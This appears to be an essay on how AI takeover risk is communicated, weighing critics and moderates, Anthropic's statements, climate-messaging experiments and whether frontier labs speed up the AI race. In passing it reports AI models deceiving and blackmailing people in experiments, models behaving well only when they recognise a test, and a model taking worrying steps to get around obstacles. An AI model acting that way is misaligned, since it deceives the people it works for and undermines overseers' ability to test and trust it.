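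A low estimate can still justify alarm. If a takeover killed all eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of it would be as bad, in expected deaths, as the certain loss of 400 million. So a critic can ask moderates to state the stakes as clearly as the probability, and to say which disaster the probability refers to. Bensinger also holds companies to a higher standard than other speakers. He argued that someone who builds a product that endangers everyone has to raise the loudest possible alarm to even begin to justify building it. On that view, a chief executive has a greater duty to warn people than a professor with the same 5% estimate, and answering honestly when asked does not fulfill that duty.

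Critics can also mistake a low estimate for complacency. Bensinger concluded from the philosopher Will MacAskill's short review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that MacAskill was broadly content with how AI companies were behaving. Shlegeris pointed out that the review called the risk of takeover "enormously important". He understood MacAskill to put that risk at perhaps 5%, to consider this far too high, and to think the companies reckless. On this reading, MacAskill was more hopeful than MIRI about what would happen even if people handled the problem badly, which is close to Karnofsky's position. Bensinger thanked Shlegeris for the correction. If a professional in the field can misread a worried review this way, a busy official can too, and moderates have to write with that in mind.

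### How reassuring Anthropic sounds

Bensinger's complaint about Anthropic is about what its average statement conveys, with more weight given to the statements it tries hardest to publicise, so it does not depend on whether the company has ever said anything frightening. Nobody has calculated that average, so the case rests on examples, and his examples look different when compared with the original statements.

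Bensinger quoted Amodei as telling the United States Senate that "the abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" makes them hard for policymakers to approach, so it may be best to start with more immediate ones. Bensinger objected that nobody who expects powerful AI within a few years should call its dangers distant. The quotation is accurate, but it dates from July 2023 and omits Amodei's warnings in the same testimony. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) also warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years and named a possible threat to humanity as a whole. He said that rigorous safety standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

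Still, the grave threats Amodei expected within three years were about people misusing AI, above all to make biological weapons. He classed loss of control of AI as a long-term danger, saying it might sound like science fiction but was "at least potentially real". A senator could have left the hearing alarmed about terrorists and fairly relaxed about takeover. That would have been a fair impression of Amodei's views if he thought takeover unlikely. Bensinger's objection has more force against anyone who repeats the language now, because by January 2026 Amodei himself was writing that powerful AI might be only one or two years away.

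Bensinger was also unimpressed by Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei gave it on stage in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) confirms that he was answering a question and said he hated the term. Bensinger argued that outsiders have no idea what "really, really badly" means. The vagueness could mislead in either direction, since some listeners will picture a recession, while others, having heard the question, will think Amodei gave a 25% chance of extinction, which may be far above his real estimate.

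Amodei's January 2026 essay is the most disputed case. He urges readers to "avoid doomerism", which he describes as thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", and says that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was attacking anyone who spoke too plainly. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research whom Bensinger quotes, thought the essay strongly implied that Anthropic had the problem under control and could build powerful AI without unreasonable risk if it had a small lead that it could use to be cautious.

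Most of the essay's discussion of misaligned AI is not reassuring. Amodei describes Claude, Anthropic's own model, deceiving and blackmailing people in experiments. He warns that a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test, and he calls the combination of intelligence, agency and poor control "a recipe for existential danger". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also presented the essay as a warning to the world.

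But Greenblatt's reading fits the end of that discussion fairly well. There Amodei says he is optimistic that training, inspecting models' inner workings, disclosure and rules can deal with the danger, and that he worries most about society's rules and the least responsible companies. He hopes that withholding chips from autocracies will give democracies a lead, which they could use as a buffer to build more carefully. He says that misalignment has a "measurable probability" but never gives a figure, which is a large omission for an author who wants those closest to the technology to "simply tell the truth".

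Amodei also judges the pessimists' beliefs partly by their effects. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". If it is false, that is reason enough to reject it, but even if it were true, its effect on morale would be no reason to report a more optimistic estimate. The same argument from accuracy defends moderates. Bensinger replied that Amodei's own doubts about an agreement with China looked much more self-fulfilling, since governments that expect talks to fail have little reason to begin them.

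Bensinger's last example is a parody in which Anthropic cheerfully announces that Mythos, a model it unveiled in April 2026, is its "most aligned model yet". Anthropic did say nearly that, but its technical documentation, as quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, adds that Mythos "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released, because it was so much more capable. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos also includes both the good news and a warning that the model sometimes took worrying steps to get around obstacles. The parody omits these warnings, although Bensinger could fairly reply that far more people see an announcement than read a technical report.

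Later that year Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, who stressed that he was not speaking for the company, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. The company's assessment and Hubinger's may be compatible, because the company was rating the models it had already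 built and Hubinger, writing soon afterwards, was thinking about the next ten years. Few outsiders would know that, so readers might struggle to reconcile the two.

This was the plain speech Bensinger had asked for, though it came from employees' personal posts, not the company's announcements. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and millions of people learned for the first time that leading researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. Such estimates had been public for years, so the surprise supports Bensinger's point that publishing a warning doesn't ensure that people hear it.

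The reaction also helps explain why companies are cautious. Many people treated Hubinger's statement as a blunder or as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing, and Newport responded with a piece titled *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*. Part of the trouble was that people understood the same number differently. As Axios put it, a 10% risk can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but almost nobody would board a plane with those odds.

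## Morale, and what experiments show about hopeful and alarming messages

Moderates can also answer the complacency charge by arguing that realistic hope keeps useful work going, because people who think they are doomed burn out, give up or bet everything on long shots. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon made a similar case about global warming in *Climate Change*. She argued that two kinds of despair about whether cutting one's own emissions achieves anything rest on unsound judgements, and then discussed how hope helps people act effectively.

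A hopeful estimate can be useful without being accurate, so McKinnon had to argue that the despair was mistaken as well as harmful. But critics who say optimism breeds complacency are objecting to its effects, so if gloom also reduces effort, they have to count that as a drawback of the bleak message they prefer.

### Working when the odds look hopeless

In his 2022 post on "death with dignity", Yudkowsky acknowledged that people might struggle to stay motivated, because he thought humanity's chances of survival were so low that doubling them would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He proposed that people instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, and he defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival.

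If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. A project that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, as does one that raises it from 50% to 67%. On this scale, the S-shaped success curve no longer has a flat bottom, so someone working when survival is unlikely can still see progress.

The new scale doesn't change the stakes. The first project still adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, and the second adds 17. But with eight billion people alive, 0.1 points amounts to eight million lives saved in expectation, so even someone who accepts Yudkowsky's odds has a strong reason to work. Near-zero odds mainly remove the feeling of making progress.

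Yudkowsky's account of his own effort fits the morale reply only in part. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and that by 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. This is how a person should behave under Karnofsky's argument about the curve. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he had partly burned himself out during the more hopeful period, a choice he did not regret, so his hope led to exhaustion as well as effort.

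He also agreed that desperate people chase miracles, and was harsher about it than most moderates. Such people, he wrote, assume their scheme will work because otherwise everyone is dead, and they reason the same way each time they meet another unpleasant fact. He thought these schemes usually did harm and took resources from sounder projects. Some of the replies to his post supported his view. One reader suggested implanting an electrode in a researcher's brain so a colleague could reward good work with bursts of pleasure. Another said the post had brought them to tears.

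Yudkowsky accepted that hopelessness saps motivation but thought people could find motivation in another goal. He rejected lying to keep people's spirits up, because it would make the words of good people worthless. If the other goal does motivate people, nobody has a reason to prefer the hopeful message for the sake of morale, but it may not work for many people. A climate activist replied that paralysing depression had become one of the main threats to their movement, and that the movement had made progress against it with training and support. The activist added that optimism had proved neither necessary nor even helpful for the kind of hope that makes people act.

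In a footnote to his 2023 essay, Karnofsky wrote that he would be at least as happy doing work that assumed the pessimists were right, so the argument that optimism sustains morale does not apply to him.

### Is belief in miracles convenient?

Karnofsky suspected that counting on a miracle suits people who dislike public relations, which amounts to a counter-charge. He said that he did not normally like making such accusations, but that this one felt like the elephant in the room.

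A convenient belief can still be true, so suspicion about motives is a reason to check it more carefully. This applies to Karnofsky as well. He believes that standards, good relations with regulators and competent organisations all help, which is convenient because he co-founded a foundation that pays for such things.

He also argued, without appealing to anyone's motives, that hardly any goal depends on intellectual breakthroughs alone, so it would be strange if this one did. Pessimists can reply that this goal is unusual, because a safety standard can't specify how to align a superhuman AI if nobody knows how. But a standard can still prohibit building one, and getting governments to adopt such a rule takes a lot of political work.

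Yudkowsky and Soares took up public relations without becoming any more hopeful, so a dislike of it cannot have been what kept them pessimistic. The view that pessimism is mainly an excuse for avoiding politics had some basis in 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote that the problem was not primarily a social or political one of getting people to listen, and the efforts he praised were largely technical. But by 2025 he and Soares were calling for a halt in their book for the general public.

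### Good news and bad news about the climate

Psychologists have tested hopeful and alarming messages mostly in climate research, where people have debated their effects for longer. Troy et al. (2025) report in *Can you picture it* that some scholars warn that frightening messages make people feel helpless, while others think that people who lose sight of the threat will become complacent.

In the main experiment of *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016), 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing carbon emissions. The researchers had real good news to use, because global emissions had stopped growing in 2014. As critics of hope would expect, the optimistic message left people feeling less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one, and did less to increase their motivation to help limit climate change.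 It also didn't make people feel more able to make a difference, although supporters of hopeful messages had predicted it would. In a separate study of 574 people, motivation was much more strongly correlated with negative emotions than with hopeful ones.

These results fit each step of the complacency charge, since people who read good news felt less threatened and ended up less motivated than people who read bad news. However, participants only reported their motivation, and the good news they read was that things were already improving. Karnofsky instead told readers in 2023 that the outcome was open and that extra effort was especially valuable. His 2025 remark that things will probably turn out well even if people do a horrible job is closer to what Hornsey and Fielding tested.

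The same fact can also either frighten or reassure. In *Downward Counterfactuals and Motivation*, McMullen and Markman ran three studies of people who thought about how things could have been worse. When the thought alarmed them, their motivation to improve rose, an effect the researchers called the wake-up call. When it made the real outcome look good by comparison, motivation fell, which they called the Pangloss effect after Voltaire's incurable optimist. In two of the studies, the comparison the researchers prompted influenced participants' decisions about an investment. A reader who is told that humanity has an even chance of surviving AI could react in either way, depending on whether they focus on the chance of survival or the chance of extinction.

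The largest experiment gives less support to alarming messages. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, while a control group read a literary passage. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. Participants could also do a tedious task, searching pages for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed, up to eight.

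The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other intervention, with a 94% chance that the true effect lay between 9.8% and 14.6%. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also appeared to reduce support for climate policy among people who began with low or moderate belief in climate change. Other interventions raised belief and policy support the most, but only by 2.3 and 2.6 points on scales of 0 to 100.

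Helplessness could explain the drop in tree planting, since people who had just read about a vast disaster may have seen little point in planting a few trees. But the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and the task came at the end, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the drops remained and five interventions increased tree planting, but the gloomy message was not one of them. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that gloomy messages make people work harder, though it doesn't prove that they cause despair. A frightening message about AI might reach millions of people without leading any lab to test a model for longer.

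Vlasceanu and colleagues also asked academics and members of the public to predict the results for American participants. Academics predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as assuming that no intervention would work. This should make people less confident that hope leads to complacency or that gloom leads to despair.

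The kind of hope may matter more than the amount. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that separated constructive hope, such as the belief that humanity will rise to the occasion, from false hope, such as the belief that nature will take care of the problem. It also separated constructive doubt, such as the belief that most people are unwilling to act, from the fatalistic belief that humans cannot affect the climate at all. People with constructive hope and people with constructive doubt were both more willing to take steps such as contacting officials, signing petitions or supporting climate policies. The survey cannot show whether these attitudes made people more willing to act, since people who are already active may adopt attitudes that fit what they do.

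Karnofsky's view contains several of these attitudes. He gives society's handling of AI a score of nearly zero, which resembles constructive doubt, and his claim that many kinds of work improve the odds resembles constructive hope. His claim that luck might be enough may be true, but it is closer to false hope because a good outcome would then depend on luck rather than on what people do. If the survey's findings apply here, the parts of his message about what people can do are better for morale than the part about luck.

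### The prospect of a technical rescue

Climate researchers have also studied whether people relax when they hear that technology might save them. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, without cutting emissions. Critics fear that the prospect alone will weaken efforts to cut emissions. They call this a moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people with cover may take more risks. Karnofsky's hope that AI systems will do much of the work of making AI safe raises a similar worry.

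Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, tested the idea on 610 people in Britain. Everyone read a factsheet about geoengineering, covering solar methods and carbon dioxide removal. It ended with a quotation from an invented scientist. In one version he warned that geoengineering would distract people from cutting emissions. In another he welcomed it as a way for people to keep driving and flying. In the control version he only described the technology.

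Participants then rated how far they agreed that knowing about geoengineering made them less inclined to change their own behaviour. Neither argument had a significant effect on their answers. Compared with the control version, the standardised coefficients were about 0.02 for the warning and 0.03 for the welcome, where 0 means no relationship. Participants' own outlook was a much stronger predictor, with coefficients of 0.34 for valuing wealth, power and personal achievement and 0.26 for scepticism about climate change. Richer participants were also somewhat more likely to agree.

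The warning did make readers more likely to agree that geoengineering would reduce other people's motivation (a coefficient of 0.11). Members of environmental groups were also more likely to expect this of other people and of politicians. The charge that AI moderates encourage complacency is also a claim about how other people will react, and people who care about a problem may be too quick to believe such claims.

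Everyone in the experiment read about geoengineering, so it could not show whether hearing about the technology makes people relax. Corner and Pidgeon describe another experiment, by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which some people read about geoengineering and others did not. Those who read about it were slightly more concerned about climate change. This also held among people who tended to play down the danger, perhaps because geoengineering offered them a remedy that did not involve regulating business. Corner and Pidgeon also report that in focus groups for a 2009 Royal Society report, several participants said they would do more themselves if they saw government and industry investing in geoengineering.

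These studies offer little support for the fear of moral hazard, although they rely on what people said about their concern or intentions. Kahan and colleagues' result also suggests one way moderates could increase caution. An executive who thinks the only answer to AI risk is to close the company has a strong motive to deny the risk, but can admit it exists after hearing that affordable precautions would help.

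### Messages about AI

Experiments on messages about AI have mostly tested alarming ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it was already causing, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

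The first part of that result matters most here because it shows that warnings about AI can change how dangerous people think it is. Hopeful messages presumably can too, although Hoes and Gilardi's cheerful headlines were about AI's benefits, not its safety. Their experiments also measured concern rather than action. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas, which matter most for safety work.

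In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see what might mobilise them. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while the risks to jobs and children had the most potential. The researchers take the danger of extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious reason to find that warnings of extinction work badly. They suggest that these warnings fail because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

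This counts against critics who think louder warnings would produce more action, but it does not show that optimism works better. Trippenbach and colleagues compared one danger with another and did not test a reassuring message about takeover, which might have mobilised even fewer people. Warnings of extinction can attract attention, and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached a very large audience less than a year after the study. But in Vlasceanu and colleagues' experiment, too, alarming messages were good at getting people to share information and poor at getting them to do work.

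Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing the people who build AI. He surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom about 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

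Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to show that the passages caused the rise. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. About 90% of the people he contacted did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Field also measured people's opinions but not their effort, and none of the passages argued that alignment might be manageable.

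Field's figures from before the reading are more useful. When asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, a firm rejection, while people in industry averaged 3.57, closer to agreement than to neutrality. The industry group had only about 18 people, and Field does not say how many of them worked at frontier labs. If they were typical of industry, though, their answers support Karnofsky's remark that many players in AI do not believe in the risks, and the complacency charge would apply mainly to safety researchers and to worried colleagues in positions of power.

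### From the public to the labs

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether optimism makes AI developers complacent. Such an experiment would give lab staff or executives a hopeful message, a bleak one or none, and record what they then did about safety. Results from the public are a poor substitute, and they could overstate or understate the effect on developers.

These experiments may understate the danger of complacency. Participants read one short text, whereas people at a lab may hear the same hopeful view from respected colleagues for years. Developers also have more to gain from believing it. In Corner and Pidgeon's study, the people most likely to say that a technical remedy would make them relax were climate sceptics and those who valued wealth, power and achievement. AI executives are richer than almost anyone in that sample and stand to lose a great deal if their companies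 slow down. But professionals usually have settled opinions about their own subject, and Field found little sign that a short reading changed those opinions.

The case against alarming messages may also apply poorly to AI developers. A person who plants a few trees cannot noticeably change the climate, so bad news may well make the task seem pointless. A chief executive can delay a dangerous model and so has less reason to feel helpless, although the thought of rivals who will not wait may bring back some of that feeling. Safety researchers may also react differently from the public to talk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that warnings of mortal danger first moved many of these researchers to act.

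In an article on hopeful and gloomy climate messages, the British Psychological Society wrote that governments and corporations bear most of the responsibility for acting on climate change. Experiments on individuals miss much of what these organizations do, because a company's decisions result from arguments among people with different fears and interests. A hopeful essay could help someone in finance argue for a shorter testing period even if every safety researcher at the company kept working as hard as before.

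A lab could study part of this cheaply. It could give staff essays that differ on how likely AI takeover is, describe a fictional model with worrying test results, and ask how many weeks of further testing they would require before release. People might choose differently if a real launch were at stake, but their answers would be better evidence than tree planting of whether optimism makes developers complacent.

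## From "alignment may be manageable" to "we should build it"

Safety-minded labs rarely argue that they should build frontier models because AI will probably turn out fine. Their case combines a fairly hopeful view of alignment with a gloomy view of everyone else in the race:

- Alignment may yield to ordinary effort.
- Others will build powerful AI whatever a careful lab does.
- A careful lab at the frontier can spread cheap safeguards, influence the rules and gather evidence about the danger.
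- These gains outweigh the harm the lab does by speeding up the race.
- Therefore a careful lab should build frontier models.

Anthropic's leaders and Karnofsky have between them defended every step, though the emphasis has changed over time.

### How the case developed

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company that feared AI would train it. Anthropic expected some of the worst dangers to appear only in systems close to human ability, and some of its safety methods worked only on large models. It also thought that if large models proved very dangerous, only people who had them could demonstrate the danger convincingly.

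The company admitted that such research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. At the time, it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but prioritized using it for safety research. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic also described three scenarios: alignment might be easy, with existing methods nearly sufficient; difficult but possible with a large, focused effort; or essentially impossible. The company expected its safety research to matter most in the second scenario. If alignment was easy, much less would depend on what Anthropic did. If it was impossible, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. The case for a careful lab therefore needs only moderate optimism. Too much would weaken it, because if alignment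 were easy, careless companies would manage it too.

By January 2026 the emphasis had moved from the needs of research to the behaviour of rivals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". He expected authoritarian countries to carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he saw no way to convince them to stop. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he could imagine slowing it slightly.

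Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a frontier lab can reduce the danger in three ways. It can make safety measures so cheap and practical that competitors copy them. It can earn a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit, which pressures other companies to become more responsible. And it can tell the world how powerful models behave, which helps even if no competitor changes anything.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this pressure a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates might praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other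 companies a false impression of what recruits want.

Safety measures do spread, but it is less clear that they reduce the risk of takeover. One of Karnofsky's examples was Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Anthropic had to work hard to make them function and even harder to make them cheap to run. Amodei wrote in January, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that some other companies had adopted similar filters against biological weapons. These filters target misuse by people and don't stop a model from pursuing its own aims. Some of Karnofsky's other examples, such as training models on human feedback, do concern alignment and have spread across the industry. He acknowledged that critics think they spread because they make AI more useful, and called this the most contentious part of the record.

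### What hope contributes

Suppose that the risk of takeover is 30% without the lab, and that the lab's safety work removes 3 percentage points. If the lab also speeds up the race enough to add 2 points, the risk falls to 29%. If it adds 5, the risk rises to 32%. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people alive, the difference between those two results is 240 million expected deaths. The lab could be doing great good or great harm, depending on how much risk it adds by speeding up the race, which nobody has measured.

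The benefit of the safety work depends on whether alignment is manageable. Suppose the work removes 5 points of risk if ordinary effort is enough to solve alignment, and none if it isn't. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that ordinary effort is enough will expect the work to remove 3 points, as above. This table shows the net change in risk that people with other estimates should expect from the lab. A minus sign means the lab reduces risk overall.

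| Chance that alignment is manageable | Points removed | Net change if speeding up adds 2 | Net change if speeding up adds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| 60% | 3 | −1 | +2 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | +3 |
| 10% | 0.5 | +1.5 | +4.5 |

If speeding up the race adds 2 points, a moderate should want the lab to exist and a pessimist should want it to close, even if they disagree only about alignment. If it adds 5, the lab isn't justified even if alignment is almost certainly manageable.

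Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if well-run companies and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He doubts that they can, and considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

Even without hope that alignment is manageable, one benefit of a frontier lab could remain. If alignment is impossible, the lab might be the first to find proof and could warn everyone else. But it would have to recognise the proof in time and then announce that its own product should not exist. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems arrive. A pessimist therefore has reason to expect only a small benefit from this.

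The calculation also leaves out what AI could do for people, which matters a great deal to Amodei. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Such benefits might make a lab worth having even if it raised the risk slightly. But Karnofsky gives a good reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. He told 80,000 Hours that a substantial delay would be worth it to reduce the danger, because the benefits will more or less follow if humanity avoids disaster. The deaths of people waiting for cures are a real harm of delay, but extinction would prevent those cures altogether.

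### How much does the lab speed things up?

The harm from speeding up the race is the number of months the lab brings powerful AI forward, multiplied by the risk each lost month adds. If each lost month adds half a point of risk, then four months add 2 points and ten months add 5. People disagree about both quantities.

The smallest estimates of the time lost come from the gaps between companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic disappeared and everyone else carried on as before, the frontier would therefore move back by a few months at most.

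But without Anthropic, the others might not carry on exactly as before. The Race to the Top assumes that rivals notice what Anthropic does and change their behaviour to compete for staff and customers. Rivals who copy its safety practices to compete will also try to match its models. Amodei accepts this, saying that the leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The gap between companies doesn't measure that effect, because the others might also be moving more slowly if Anthropic didn't exist.

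Amodei adds in a footnote that a company can still create a Race to the Top from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz focused on this point because it means a lab might do much of the good without leading. To use invented figures, if a lab removes 3 points of risk and adds 2 when it leads, but removes 2.5 and adds 1 from second place, its net reduction in risk rises from 1 point to 1.5 when it gives up the lead. So a good case for taking part in the race may not justify trying to win it.

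Anthropic seems to have moved from a cautious position to a leading one. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. It later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026. Any harm from speeding up is probably larger now than it was in 2023.

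Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a slowdown ten or twenty years ago would have been less valuable because people were not doing much with the extra time, but that he would really like things to slow down today. On this view, the early acceleration is easier to excuse, but each month that Anthropic takes off the schedule now does more harm.

### Did Anthropic's founders start the race they feared?

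The largest estimates come from people who look further back. Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the AI Safety Camp training programme, calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". He starts with OpenAI, where Dario Amodei and several of his future co-founders worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published evidence that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Ellen thinks this gave competitors a recipe.

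According to Ellen, one of the group's reasons for scaling up was that somebody else would soon do it anyway. Ellen argues that nobody else was ready to. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, but held back from training on copyrighted text. Even after GPT-3 came out, Google's head of AI research could not persuade executives to invest much more in language models. Google treated the matter as an emergency only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, such a product would have arrived at least a few years later.

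Another of their reasons was that holding back might be dangerous. If developers waited while computer chips became cheaper and more plentiful, someone could later use them all at once to make a sudden leap that nobody was ready for. Ellen objects that a reckless company could use the same excuse, and adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later sought investment in new chip factories, which would have supplied more hardware for such a leap.

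Google's hesitation is good evidence that the race did not have to begin when it did, but weaker evidence for "a few years", which is a guess about what Google, Meta or a Chinese company would have done without GPT-3. The estimate also covers everything OpenAI did, not only the work of the people who left to start Anthropic. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong, but did not go through them. Karnofsky thinks that people worried about safety were often the first to notice what AI could do, but that others were probably not far behind.

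Ellen's verdict also depends on his view of alignment. He skips the details of Anthropic's technical safety research because he gives it little or no weight, and he believes nobody can control advanced AI well enough to stay safe. That puts him below the bottom row of the table, where any acceleration makes the lab harmful. Someone with a more moderate view of alignment could accept his whole account of OpenAI's history and still think Anthropic does more good than harm.

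Even if the founders did speed up AI, their backers may not have made much difference. Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, said that the founders would have had no trouble raising the money elsewhere, and that he could not see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined. This is plausible for an investor, because money is easy to replace, but it is less persuasive for the founders themselves. Bensinger said he was usually at least a little sceptical when people blamed someone for worsening the race, because another person might have stepped in. He thought this excuse was harder to make for effective altruists, whose mixture of talents and beliefs was unusual. If people with rare abilities can make an unusual difference to safety, as Anthropic hopes, they can also do so when they work on capabilities.

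### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Critics often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Karnofsky accepts the usual moral lesson, that you ought to behave differently when everyone would be better off if people like you did, as with littering. But he denies that AI is such a case. He told 80,000 Hours that most of the players do not want to slow down and would be delighted if Anthropic left, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He compared them to tigers in the wilderness, which a person can fight off without betraying a partner.

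His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the dilemma might have been real when the race involved only OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose leaders were more anxious about AI than many later entrants. Wiblin also wondered whether some leaders were more worried than they admitted. Karnofsky thought this was at most a minor factor. He said he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to secretly want a slowdown, and that he would be very surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

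A year later, some of them said so openly. In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers did so and everyone could verify it, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had shaken Altman and led OpenAI to pause training. He said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called for a slower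 pace in September.

Musk's response is the sort of surprise Karnofsky had in mind, but it is only a statement. A company that is behind loses nothing by praising a slowdown it never expects to happen, and the leading company may like a slowdown that preserves its lead. The labs also disagreed about who should decide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments should set the rules, not private companies acting alone. None of this shows what Chinese developers would do.

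The labs' actions are slightly better evidence. OpenAI's pause followed a security breach, but Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without any such incident. That was a small unilateral pause, and Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's rise doesn't show that caution costs a lab nothing, but it counts against the idea that investors punish any lab that slows down.

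Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma matters less for the choice to quit than either side suggests.

| What the rivals want | What they do if one careful lab stops | What could slow everyone down |
|---|---|---|
| To race in any case, like Karnofsky's tigers | Keep racing | Laws, or denying them chips |
| To race, though they would prefer that nobody did | Keep racing | An agreement that someone can enforce |
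| To slow down if enough others do | Perhaps follow | Proof that the others are slowing down |

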